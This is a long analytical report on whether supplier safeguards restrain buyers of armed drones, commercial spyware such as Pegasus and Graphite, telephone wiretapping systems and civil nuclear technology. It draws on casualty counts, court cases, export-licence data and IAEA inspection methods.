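Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, which the British watchdog updated in November 2026, lists 54 states with armed medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. Its earlier counts were 26 in May 2022, 34 in March 2023 and 48 in March 2025. Some of the 54 may not be able to use them. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, and Turkmenistan may have bought Turkish ones mainly for prestige.

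China was the main supplier of armed drones at first. According to Drone Wars UK, nine of the eleven states that acquired them between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Turkey then became the main supplier. Since the beginning of 2021, it has supplied 24 states with their first armed drones and sold to eight more that already had some. The United States has supplied only a few countries, mostly NATO allies. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* names Britain, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy as countries that had American-made armed drones by March 2025.

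New owners also tend to use the aircraft differently. By early 2024, 15 states had used these drones inside their own borders and 12 had used them against targets in other countries. Obama's rule covered strikes abroad, where foreign governments and journalists were putting pressure on Washington. A government bombing rebels at home may face less outside scrutiny, and it sometimes controls who can reach the site.

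Suppliers seem to have placed few limits on how buyers use their drones. Small Wars Journal says that Chinese sales in Africa carry no human rights conditions. War on the Rocks reports that Turkey has not raised concerns with its African customers over allegations that they used its drones in atrocities. BISI's *Turkey's Drone Industry* points out that Turkey's customers depend on it for guided weapons, spare parts and software updates. Turkey could withhold these as a supplier-held safeguard.

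The record of deliveries suggests that Turkey has seldom used that power. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch documented heavy civilian casualties from strikes by Burkina Faso's Turkish drones. By April the country had received at least two Akincis, a larger Turkish model. Turkey also sent Mali more drones after strikes around the town of Kidal killed at least 12 civilians in November 2023. Turkey may have signed the contracts before these deaths, or objected in private, but it still delivered the drones in both cases.

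### Civilian deaths in six African states

Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* (2025) reports that drone strikes in Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan killed at least 943 civilians in at least 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024. Nearly half of the deaths were in Ethiopia, according to ADF Magazine (2025).

The researchers began with ACLED, a database of political violence, and selected events that killed or hurt civilians and were explicitly recorded as drone strikes. They also included events recorded only as "air strikes" if other reports confirmed that a drone was involved, and left out cases that remained ambiguous. They then looked for further evidence from news organisations, human rights investigators, the United Nations and local witnesses.

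Drone Wars UK published the resulting list with its sources, so others can check it. Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International investigated some of the strikes, but the only evidence for others is a single broadcast or social media posts. Two entries give no number of deaths. Adding the lowest figure in each of the 50 entries gives about 905 deaths, which is below the published minimum, but the discrepancy is small for a count of this kind. The true toll could well be higher because journalists cannot reach many of these areas.

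#### The strike on Dedebit

On 7 January 2022, during Ethiopia's war in the northern region of Tigray, a strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit killed at least 57 civilians. Estimates of the wounded range from 30 to 100. Human Rights Watch identified fragments of a MAM-L, a small laser-guided Turkish weapon usually carried by the TB2 drone. By late 2021, photographs and satellite images had confirmed that Ethiopia was using armed drones.

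The fragments identify the weapon, and Ethiopia's possession of suitable drones strongly suggests that its military carried out the strike. Investigators cannot determine from the fragments whether the crew knew what the camp was. The crew may have had bad intelligence, mistaken the people for fighters, or not cared. In each case, the new owner had acquired an accurate weapon without a check strict enough to stop the strike.

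In Nigeria the cause is better known. In December 2023 the armed forces admitted carrying out a drone strike on the village of Tudun Biri, which killed at least 85 people gathered for a religious festival. Nigeria blamed an intelligence error, the sort of mistake a near-certainty rule is meant to prevent, and the president ordered an investigation. In April 2026 the Nigerian air force confirmed another drone attack, near Jilli, in which local and human rights groups say at least 100 civilians died.

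Somalia fits the pattern less well. The list includes strikes there that killed at least 23 civilians in March 2024, but Turkey has told UN investigators that the Turkish drones in Somalia belong to its own forces. If Turkish crews carried out those strikes, the deaths are evidence of how the supplier uses its drones rather than how a new owner does.

#### What the count cannot tell us

Drone Wars UK looked only for strikes that harmed civilians, so its figures can't give the average toll of a strike. Dividing the 943 civilian deaths by the 50 strikes gives about 19 per strike, but this leaves out every strike that killed only fighters or nobody. If the six states carried out 500 strikes, the average was about 1.9 civilian deaths, slightly below the American figure in Pakistan before July 2011. If they carried out 5,000, it was about 0.2, below the American figure after that date. If deaths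 were undercounted, the true averages would be higher in both cases. A list of all strikes, like the one the Bureau kept for Pakistan, would remove much of this uncertainty.

The count also doesn't show what these armies would have done without drones. Ethiopia had other weapons, and shelling the same towns might have killed more people. But drones also make possible some attacks that would not otherwise have happened, because they cost a fraction of what a jet or attack helicopter does and their crews are safe. Zecharias Zelalem, an analyst quoted in ADF Magazine, argues that this can make governments more confident of winning and less willing to negotiate. Drones could therefore kill fewer people per attack than artillery but more in total, by lengthening the war.

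### Export controls and how the United States eased them

The main international limit on large drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement dating from 1987. Its 35 member states aim to slow the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. They are supposed to apply a "strong presumption" against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The Reaper falls into that category.

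The Missile Technology Control Regime has large gaps as a safeguard for civilians. Its threshold depends on a drone's range and payload, not on how the buyer chooses targets. Turkey is a member but could still export the TB2 fairly freely because the drone carries only about 150 kilograms. China is not a member. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that no dedicated, binding agreement covers armed drones.

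The United States has loosened its application of the regime in stages. In July 2020, as Janes reported, it reclassified some of the most restricted drones so that American companies could sell them more easily. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review requests for large drones as it reviews requests for fighter jets such as the F-16. This removed the presumption of refusal, though requests are still reviewed. Reuters (2025) named the United Arab Emirates and countries in eastern Europe among the likely buyers, and Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, the drone family that includes the Reaper.

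The changes in 2026 mostly concerned less sensitive aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), a January rule from the Commerce Department, eased controls on some civil drones, including long-range cargo and crop-spraying models. Its new exception excluded drones that meet the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold, and the bureau expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year. The final rule, in August, went further. According to the law firm Steptoe, companies no longer need a licence to send most destinations a civil drone that flies for less than three hours and under 300 kilometres, unless it carries certain sensitive equipment. Limits on sales to military users remain.

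China moved the other way, at least on paper. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that from 18 November exporters need a licence for certain drones, engines, autopilots and related technology. The commerce ministry mentioned non-proliferation as a reason but also promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. The effect depends on what those requirements are and whether officials refuse any applications.

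#### American conditions of sale

The United States relies on end-use assurances, in which a buyer promises how it will use the equipment. DroneXL (2025) reported that the September change would keep checks on end use and human rights. Checks before a sale can keep drones from the worst buyers. After delivery, how well the promise works depends on whether the supplier can detect violations and is willing to act on them, for instance by withholding missiles or spare parts.

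Some supporters of the new policy see this weakness. *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*, an opinion article in Air Force Times, calls on Washington to pair the policy with strict non-proliferation terms and strong oversight, and warns that the ability to compete with China "is not, in itself, a strategy".

### Did American restraint hand the market to China and Turkey?

An American official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones, after it had been "ceding that space to Turkey and China". This implies that buyers would have chosen American drones if Washington had let them, and that refusing to sell did not stop them from getting armed drones.

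The early Chinese sales suggest that American refusals did send customers to a supplier they liked less. Saudi Arabia ordered Chinese armed drones in 2014, Iraq and the UAE had theirs in 2015, and Jordan followed in 2016. All four were American partners, and some were unhappy with what they got. Jordan put its drones up for sale, and by 2019 only one of Iraq's was working. The UAE has continued to ask for American drones.

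Turkey's success is harder to explain this way, since it also took business from China, which was not bound by American rules. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, puts the price of a TB2 at around $5 million, compared with about $20 million for a Reaper. Whole packages differ even more. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft. Breaking Defense's *US greenlights potential $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone deal for Qatar* describes a proposed sale of eight American aircraft with hundreds of bombs and several radars, which would come to roughly $245 million each. The packages are too different for a strict comparison, but Togo and Burkina Faso were never likely to choose one like Qatar's.

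Turkish drones had also succeeded in combat, helping Libya's UN-recognised government defend Tripoli and Azerbaijan retake territory in 2020. Turkey's sales did not slow after Washington eased its policy that July. This is an imperfect test of the easing, because Joe Biden's administration paused a sale to the UAE and never approved Qatar's request. Donald Trump's administration approved the Qatari sale in March 2025, as Newsday reported, six months before the reinterpretation. The old rules therefore allowed a president to approve such a sale, and some of the restraint was a political choice about particular buyers.

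The United States probably lost several wealthy customers in the Middle East by refusing to sell them armed drones, but these refusals explain much less of Turkey's trade with poorer African states. Small Wars Journal counts 247 American drones in Africa, of which only 29 date from after 2020. It blames tighter controls and politics for the low recent number, but its inventory also includes surveillance drones. Even if Washington had approved every request, most of the governments in Drone Wars UK's investigation would probably still have bought from Turkey or China.

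### Would American sales have carried safeguards with them?

A stronger humanitarian argument for selling is that if a government is going to buy a drone anyway, it is better for the drone to come with conditions. American vetting, training and control over spare parts might restrain the buyer a little, unlike a purchase from a Chinese seller that imposes no conditions.

The Pakistan study is discouraging on this point because American crews flew similar drones under both standards, yet the number of civilians they killed per strike differed by a factor of about four. The near-certainty rule was a president's order to American forces, and it does not apply to foreign buyers of the Reaper. Nor did it cover American strikes in declared war zones such as Afghanistan, where an American drone killed ten civilians in August 2021 after its operators mistook them for a terrorist threat.

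There is also little experience by which to judge buyers' assurances. The United States has sold armed drones mainly to allies with their own military lawyers, parliaments and free press. If those countries use the drones carefully, the reason may be these institutions rather than any promise to Washington. Assurances would matter most for buyers without such institutions, but the United States used to turn most of those buyers away.

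Competition for these buyers puts pressure on sellers to loosen their conditions. A government that wants to bomb rebels without being questioned has a reason to prefer buying from Turkey, so an American seller can win its business only by being much better in some other way or by asking fewer questions too. The people who live where the drones are used would benefit most from strict terms, but they have no part in the sale.

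Saudi Arabia could provide a useful test of whether the American promises make any difference. It already has Chinese and Turkish armed drones, and if its request for more than 100 American ones succeeds, it will fly aircraft from three suppliers under three sets of terms. If investigators could establish which type carried out each strike, they could compare the civilian toll.

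## Spyware and wiretapping systems sold for lawful investigation

Buyers of Turkish drones depend on Turkey for weapons and spare parts, and governments that buy spyware probably depend on their supplier even more. Commercial spyware is hacking software that private companies sell to police forces and intelligence agencies. It gets into a phone through flaws in the phone's software. Companies such as Apple keep finding and fixing these flaws, so a customer regularly needs new ways in. The supplier could withhold these if it objected to how the customer used the spyware.

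### What the vendors sell and what they promise

The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (Berger, 2026), an agency that infects a phone with Pegasus can read encrypted messages, track the phone's location, and switch on its microphone and camera. Encryption doesn't stop Pegasus from reading messages because it protects them only as they travel between phones, and Pegasus reads them on the phone itself. Early versions worked only if the target clicked a malicious link, but later ones used "zero-click" attacks, which need no action by the target.

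This is also why investigators want spyware. Police with a warrant could once tap a suspect's telephone line, but many criminals now use encrypted apps. NSO says its technology is for preventing and investigating terrorism and crime, and the Israeli military reportedly used Pegasus to try to find hostages in Gaza. Some agencies surely use spyware against terrorists and traffickers, and the dispute is about whom else they use it against.

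Vendors say they sell only to governments and vet each customer, and their contracts limit what the customer may do. Exporting countries usually require a licence for the sale. After the sale, records of use can help someone investigate a complaint, and the vendor can cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Israel requires a company to have one licence to trade in defence equipment and another for each sale abroad. NSO's exports appear to have complied with Israeli law. But the government that issued the licences also wanted some of the sales. Berger cites reports that Pegasus was part of the diplomacy between Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and that Mexico and Panama shifted their votes at the United Nations in Israel's favour after gaining access to the spyware. After journalists revealed widespread abuses in 2021, Israel tightened its oversight and said it had revoked thousands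 of export licences, although it is unclear how many were for spyware.

Vendors give conflicting accounts of how much they control after a sale. Rozen, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, cites court documents that describe installing Pegasus as "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of". An NSO spokesperson said that clients alone operate the system and that the company cannot see the intelligence they gather. Both statements could be partly true, because NSO might handle the infection of a phone without seeing what the customer takes from it. Even then, NSO could probably keep a list of the phones attacked.

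Hinako Sugiyama, who supervises a human rights law clinic at the University of California, Irvine, told Rozen that police should log every action they take with spyware. Many products are designed to leave no traces, and vendors advertise this. But a product that leaves nothing on the target's phone could still keep a log on the customer's computers, so its use could still be audited.

### How investigators trace an infection

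An investigation often begins when Apple or WhatsApp warns a user of a suspected attack. The user may then take the phone to specialists such as Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The specialists search the phone for traces of the attack and for contact with servers they have already linked to a particular spyware product.

On 29 April 2025 Apple warned a group of iPhone users, and two journalists among them agreed to have their phones examined. Schneier, in *Paragon Spyware Used to Spy on European Journalists*, quotes Citizen Lab's conclusion "with high confidence" that both had been targeted with Graphite, a product of the Israeli company Paragon Solutions. Paganini (2025), in *Paragon Graphite Spyware used a zero-day exploit*, reports that both phones had communicated with the same spyware server. Citizen Lab also found an indicator linking both cases to one Paragon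 customer, but it did not identify the customer.

Identifying the government behind a spyware infection is usually the hardest part of an investigation. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) found that someone had repeatedly infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former member of the European Parliament. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026) dates the infections to around 21 October 2022 and to 6 and 7 March 2023. At the time, Kouloglou was a substitute member of the parliamentary committee investigating Pegasus, the spyware used on his phone, and similar products.

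CTech reports that some of the attackers' activity resembled earlier attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists in exile. The evidence pointed to one of NSO's government clients, but The Next Web's *EU lawmaker who investigated spyware abuse was hacked with Pegasus* says that Citizen Lab did not identify which one. Kouloglou blames the Greek government, but Citizen Lab told The Record that it had no indication that Greece was responsible. The known Greek spying scandal involved a different product, Predator.

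When researchers do name a government, they often rely on circumstantial evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that researchers concluded Azerbaijan was probably a Pegasus customer. They found servers linked to Azerbaijan, and the victims included journalists, activists and a UN worker in Armenia, Azerbaijan's opponent in a war. This evidence is persuasive, but weaker than the evidence that the victims' phones contained Pegasus.

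A phone with no traces of spyware may never have been infected, or the spyware may have removed them. Traces can also last for years. Kouloglou learned of the attacks in May 2026, more than three years after the last known infection.

### Pegasus and its customers

In 2021 a group of news organisations led by Forbidden Stories published the Pegasus Project, based on a leaked list of about 50,000 telephone numbers. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was infected, although people often treat the list as a count of victims. The evidence is firmer for about 1,400 people whom WhatsApp identified as targets of a Pegasus attack in 2019. Other reported targets included people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist, and Mexican supporters of a tax on sugary drinks, who were not plausible terrorism suspects.

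In its first transparency report, in 2021, NSO said it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016. It later told the European Parliament's inquiry that it had ended contracts with two of the fourteen EU countries it had supplied. If these claims are accurate, NSO sometimes used its most powerful safeguard, cutting off a customer's access. But it did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the misuse was or how long it lasted before NSO acted.

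#### Poland

Polish officials say the state targeted more than 500 people, including opposition politicians, with Pegasus between 2017 and 2022. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running an election campaign against the governing party, Law and Justice. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had requested the surveillance. Brejza says in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) that the attackers took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him.

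On 25 February 2026, Polish prosecutors charged two former intelligence chiefs in connection with Pegasus, and both denied wrongdoing. According to Rozen, prosecutors allege that the two men let agencies use the foreign spyware without the security accreditation that Polish law requires for systems handling classified information. The charges do not concern the choice of targets, so a conviction would not establish that Poland spied on the wrong people. Other Polish investigations into Pegasus are continuing.

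The following day a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, the group of companies behind Predator, over its use against targets including the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. Rijtano reports that this was the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The court suspended the sentences pending an appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance. Greece has so far convicted only the sellers, while Poland has charged officials over the security of the product.

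#### The WhatsApp lawsuit

Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to attack the 1,400 users. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, the first such ruling in an American court. The next year a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, which reduced the total from roughly $120,000 per targeted user to about $3,200, a much weaker deterrent.

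In October 2025 the judge also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, but the order does not bind the governments that use Pegasus. NSO had argued that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) says that NSO is appealing against the finding of liability, the order and the damages. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) reports that the judge refused to suspend the order during the appeal.

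Enforcing the order has been difficult. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links and asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Meta's evidence was a statement from one security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Meta withheld details of how the engineer found them because spyware companies could use that information to avoid detection.

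On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt because the evidence was not clear and convincing, which does not establish that NSO obeyed the order. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes the judge as saying that WhatsApp took "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. After this decision, a company may have to reveal how it detects spyware to prove a violation. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024, partly because of similar concerns.

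Individual victims have had less success. American courts dismissed two cases, one of them brought by Khashoggi's widow, largely because the cases had too little connection to the courts where the victims sued. In 2025 an appeals court revived a third, brought by journalists in El Salvador, after finding that the lower court had given too little weight to the American plaintiffs. Judges have suggested Israel as a better place to sue, but Berger found that cases there often proceed in secret and that one filed in 2018 was still at an early stage in 2025. Suing the customer can work better, as it did in January 2026, when the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay a dissident about £3 million over Pegasus spying.

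### Graphite and the promise of careful customers

Paragon presented itself as a more responsible supplier than NSO. In early 2025 it told the news site TechCrunch that it licensed its technology to a select group of democracies, chiefly the United States and its allies, and that its terms forbade illicit targeting of journalists. By then WhatsApp had found that more than 90 of its users in various countries had been targeted with Paragon's spyware.

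#### Italy

Italian intelligence services spied on Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, activists who work on migration or sea rescue. They used Graphite spyware against Casarini and Caccia, and are suspected of using it against Yambio. In 2025 Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found the surveillance lawful. Rijtano reports that the activists reject the justifications for it. If Copasir is right, officials followed the authorisation rules, and those rules allowed them to spy on activists. Selling only to democracies would not prevent this, since the contract allowed, or at least did not clearly forbid, whatever Italian law allowed.

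It is less clear who targeted the journalists. Citizen Lab examined the phones of two, including Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news site Fanpage. Copasir said it had found no evidence that Italian intelligence had targeted Pellegrino's editor, Francesco Cancellato, whom WhatsApp had also warned. The campaign group Access Now says investigations revealed that Italian authorities had targeted at least three journalists with Graphite. This goes further than the forensic evidence, which linked the targeting of Pellegrino to an unnamed Paragon customer.

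Paragon and Italy also disagree about how their contract ended. In a statement quoted by Paganini, Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against a journalist in breach of the law and the contract. Paragon says it ended the contracts when Italy declined, while Copasir described a joint decision. Under either account, Paragon lost or gave up a customer after allegations of misuse. That is rare enough to count in its favour, but it happened only after WhatsApp had warned the targets and some had gone public.

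The offer also suggests that Paragon's system kept records that could have settled the question. Italian officials reportedly refused it to avoid exposing secret operations to a foreign company. Their worry is reasonable, but it means a customer can block an audit by calling the records secret. Giving an independent judge access to the logs would avoid this problem.

Italian prosecutors had been investigating for more than a year when Violante (2026), in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*, reported that Paragon had not replied to the requests they had sent to Israel. Israeli secrecy rules may be part of the reason. Yuval Sasson, a lawyer who has reportedly represented NSO, told Berger that these rules can stop spyware companies from disclosing information even to defend themselves in foreign courts.

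Spying on people who rescue migrants continued after the contract ended. In November 2026 Sea-Watch announced that analysts had found sophisticated spyware on the phone of its spokesperson Giorgia Linardi. The spyware was apparently not one of the products that governments had used in the earlier known cases, according to *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (2026), an article by Anna Biselli for the German news site Netzpolitik. No public evidence shows who was responsible, so the case does not establish that Italy replaced Graphite. It does suggest that a government that lost access to one vendor could still get spyware elsewhere.

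#### The US immigration agency

In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. Joe Biden's administration stopped work on the contract in October, a week after it became public, to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order. The order forbids federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments.

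Donald Trump's administration lifted the stop on the contract in August 2025. Access Now points out that this does not necessarily mean anyone completed the review. By then an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with another company. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that a notice dated 20 January 2026 closed the contract, but ICE might still have access through another supplier.

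On 1 April ICE's acting director confirmed in a letter to members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware. The letter cited terrorist organisations' use of encrypted communication, and ICE says the approval also covers fentanyl trafficking. Access Now says ICE admitted using Paragon's tools, but according to Michigan Public the letter did not name a product. The letter said ICE complied with the 2023 executive order and would respect the constitution, but did not make clear whether agents must obtain a warrant. The order delayed the contract for about ten months, making it one of the few safeguards in this market that visibly stopped anything, even temporarily.

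### American pressure and its easing

The Biden administration also put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, which makes it difficult for American companies to do business with a listed firm. In 2024 it announced visa restrictions on people who misuse spyware and sanctions against people connected with Intellexa. These measures hurt companies that wanted American customers, suppliers or investors.

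In December 2025 the Trump administration removed three people linked to Intellexa from the sanctions list. The Greek court convicted one of them two months later. Five members of Congress asked the government to explain the removals, and it did not answer Rozen's questions about why it made them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the changes erode the earlier policy.

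NSO wants to leave the Entity List and sell to American agencies. It has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying since 2020, and in late 2025 it appointed David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. It also announced that American investors had bought the company. In May 2026 NSO was still on the list and the 2023 executive order was still in force. American owners could bring a spyware company more firmly under American law, but Paragon's new owner stopped replying to a senator's staff when they tried to arrange a briefing.

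### Exports licensed in the European Union

Since September 2021, EU rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) have required member states to consider human rights before licensing exports of surveillance technology. The European Commission must publish information about the license applications each year. Human Rights Watch tested how these rules work in a May 2026 study.

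The Commission's reports don't show which technologies were meant for which destinations, because its 2024 guidelines asked governments to list the two separately. A reader can learn that a member state received applications to export phone-interception systems and that Rwanda was among the destinations, but not whether the systems were meant for Rwanda. Human Rights Watch therefore asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission.

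Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden supplied documents. Several other countries said they had no exports to report. Most of the rest refused, including some of the largest exporters, and France did not reply. The Netherlands refused even though a ministry had published a version of the same data on its website.

The documents did not name companies, but some showed which technologies had gone to which countries. Poland's data for 2023 listed only telecommunications interception systems and no refusals, so Poland must have approved exports of those systems to every country on its list of destinations, including Rwanda. Bulgaria's data on approved exports showed that Azerbaijan had received intrusion software, interception systems or both in 2022.

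Rwanda and Azerbaijan both had records of surveillance abuse before the exports. Rwanda has used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch, and researchers had documented surveillance of journalists and civil society in Azerbaijan. In total, the study found exports to more than two dozen countries with well-documented histories of such abuse.

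Poland's economic development ministry replied that several agencies had assessed the Rwandan sale and found no risk that the goods would violate human rights. That finding is hard to reconcile with Rwanda's record, though the ministry may have had information about the particular user. Bulgaria's economy ministry said it had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the Azerbaijani exports because of commercial secrecy. Human Rights Watch established that a government's record of abusing surveillance technology did not prevent export approval, but not that anyone used the exported systems to commit abuses.

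The Commission defended its separate lists by saying that so few companies sell this equipment that detailed figures could identify them. The concern is reasonable, since anyone could guess the seller in a country with only one exporter. But the regulation was meant to let the public examine these sales, and the separate lists make that nearly impossible.

Another gap involves tools that extract data from locked phones. The Swedish company MSAB exports such tools, and trade records include sales to India every year from 2023. Swedish officials said the rules may not cover these tools because they were not designed specifically for covert surveillance. The study found no evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation in 2026 and could use that evaluation to close such gaps.

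### Whether any safeguard worked

The vendors' own safeguards sometimes worked after people had already been harmed. NSO says it disconnected customers, and Paragon's contract with Italy ended. These steps may have protected others from being targeted later, but nobody outside the companies can say how many. Vetting and export licences may also have prevented sales that never became public. The documented failures show only that these checks let many bad sales through.

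Protection from outside the industry is easier to see. Apple fixed the flaws that attackers had used against Kouloglou and the two journalists, and its warnings, like WhatsApp's, allowed people to have their phones checked. Such fixes protect everyone who installs them, whatever the supplier's rules, but they also hinder police using spyware lawfully against a dangerous suspect.

Sasson objects to governments blaming the vendor for what its customers do. A bank can refuse to open an account for a suspected money launderer, but Sasson thinks a spyware company has no comparable power over a state that has already bought its product. He is right that the customer should answer for its choice of targets. But NSO says it has disconnected customers that abused its product, which suggests that vendors do have some power over them.

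Pressure on a single vendor can also send customers to another. Berger cites research that found 74 governments had acquired commercial spyware or similar tools, 56 of them from Israeli companies. In 2023 Britain's cyber security agency estimated that at least 80 countries had bought spyware, and in April 2026 it estimated that about 100 had access to spyware and similar intrusion tools. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but there is no sign in them that the campaign against NSO shrank the market. The market might have grown faster without the campaign, and NSO did lose investors.

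### Why nobody can calculate an abuse rate

A vendor can reply to any list of journalists and activists by saying that it leaves out the terrorists. To settle the matter, we would need to know what share of all targets were improper:

abuse rate = improper targets ÷ all targets

Neither the total number of spyware targets nor the number targeted improperly is available. Journalists and activists are more likely than drug traffickers to take their phones to Citizen Lab, so they are heavily overrepresented among known cases. Police also have good reasons to keep successful operations secret. But many people who are improperly targeted never learn of the attack, so the known cases also understate the number of abuses.

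Data from the 2019 attack on WhatsApp partly avoid this problem, because WhatsApp detected the targets itself instead of waiting for victims to come forward. Citizen Lab helped to identify the 1,400 targets and found more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among them, or at least 7 per cent. This figure is a minimum for one attack over a short period, so it cannot be used as an abuse rate for Pegasus. The remaining targets could include criminals, politicians, diplomats and people who were never identified.

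Poland could produce a much better figure for abuse. It has an official total of more than 500 targets, and an independent panel could examine the legal grounds for each and publish the results without names. The panel would still need to define abuse, because even complete records would not settle a dispute like the one in Italy, where Copasir and the activists agree that surveillance took place but disagree about whether it was improper.

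### Wiretapping systems that intruders used

Interception systems in telephone networks can also fail because an intruder can use them without ever becoming a customer. Many countries require telephone companies to be able to copy a person's calls when a court or other authority orders it. The wiretapping function is permanently built into the equipment and works whether or not a court order is genuine, so the safeguard depends on who can operate the equipment and who checks how they used it.

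In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network to listen to more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis described the operation in a 2007 article for *IEEE Spectrum*. Vodafone's Ericsson exchanges contained the functions, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system for managing them and recording their use. The intruders installed hidden software that switched the functions on and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones. Engineers discovered the software after text messages began to fail.

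The lack of records mattered more than the lack of court orders, because a working management system would have let staff compare the taps in the exchange with the orders they had received, although skilled intruders might have falsified its records too. Vodafone removed the hidden software soon after learning of it, which probably warned the intruders and made them harder to trace.

A much larger intrusion into American telephone companies became public in 2024. The US government attributes it to a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon, and China denies involvement. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. China could have learned from the surveillance information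 which of its suspected agents the United States was watching.

The public statements do not establish that the intruders used the wiretapping systems to listen to calls, as happened in Greece. They could have obtained much of the other information from elsewhere in the networks. But the surveillance requests would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service wherever the companies stored them. Restricting exports would not have prevented either intrusion, since the intended owners already had the equipment.

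## Civil nuclear exports: safeguards backed by inspection

Most governments that import nuclear technology let foreign inspectors count the material in their plants, whereas governments that buy spyware can block an audit by calling their records secret. Countries have exported nuclear technology on a promise of peaceful use since the 1950s, so the record is longer than for armed drones or spyware. Some of the early exports came with the promise but no inspectors, and comparing them with inspected exports gives some idea of what inspection adds.

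### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of atomic energy under an international agency. The American programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and France also exported nuclear technology, so a country that the United States refused could often try another supplier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957.

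Civil and military programmes need much of the same technology. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. Enrichment raises this to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons, and the same machines can do both. A reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel.

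The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

### How the inspections work

Nuclear specialists use "safeguards" to mean specifically the IAEA's checks. These checks can detect that a government has diverted material, but they can't physically stop the diversion. They prevent harm mainly by making governments expect to be caught and by giving other countries time to respond.

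A government first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that holds it. The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and the inspectors check them against what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves in and out of storage. As long as the seals and cameras work, inspectors have an unbroken record, which they call "continuity of knowledge", and do not have to measure everything again.

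The IAEA's standard measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a country would need for a first bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much material before a government could make a weapon from it, which means within about a month for separated plutonium and a year for ordinary reactor fuel.

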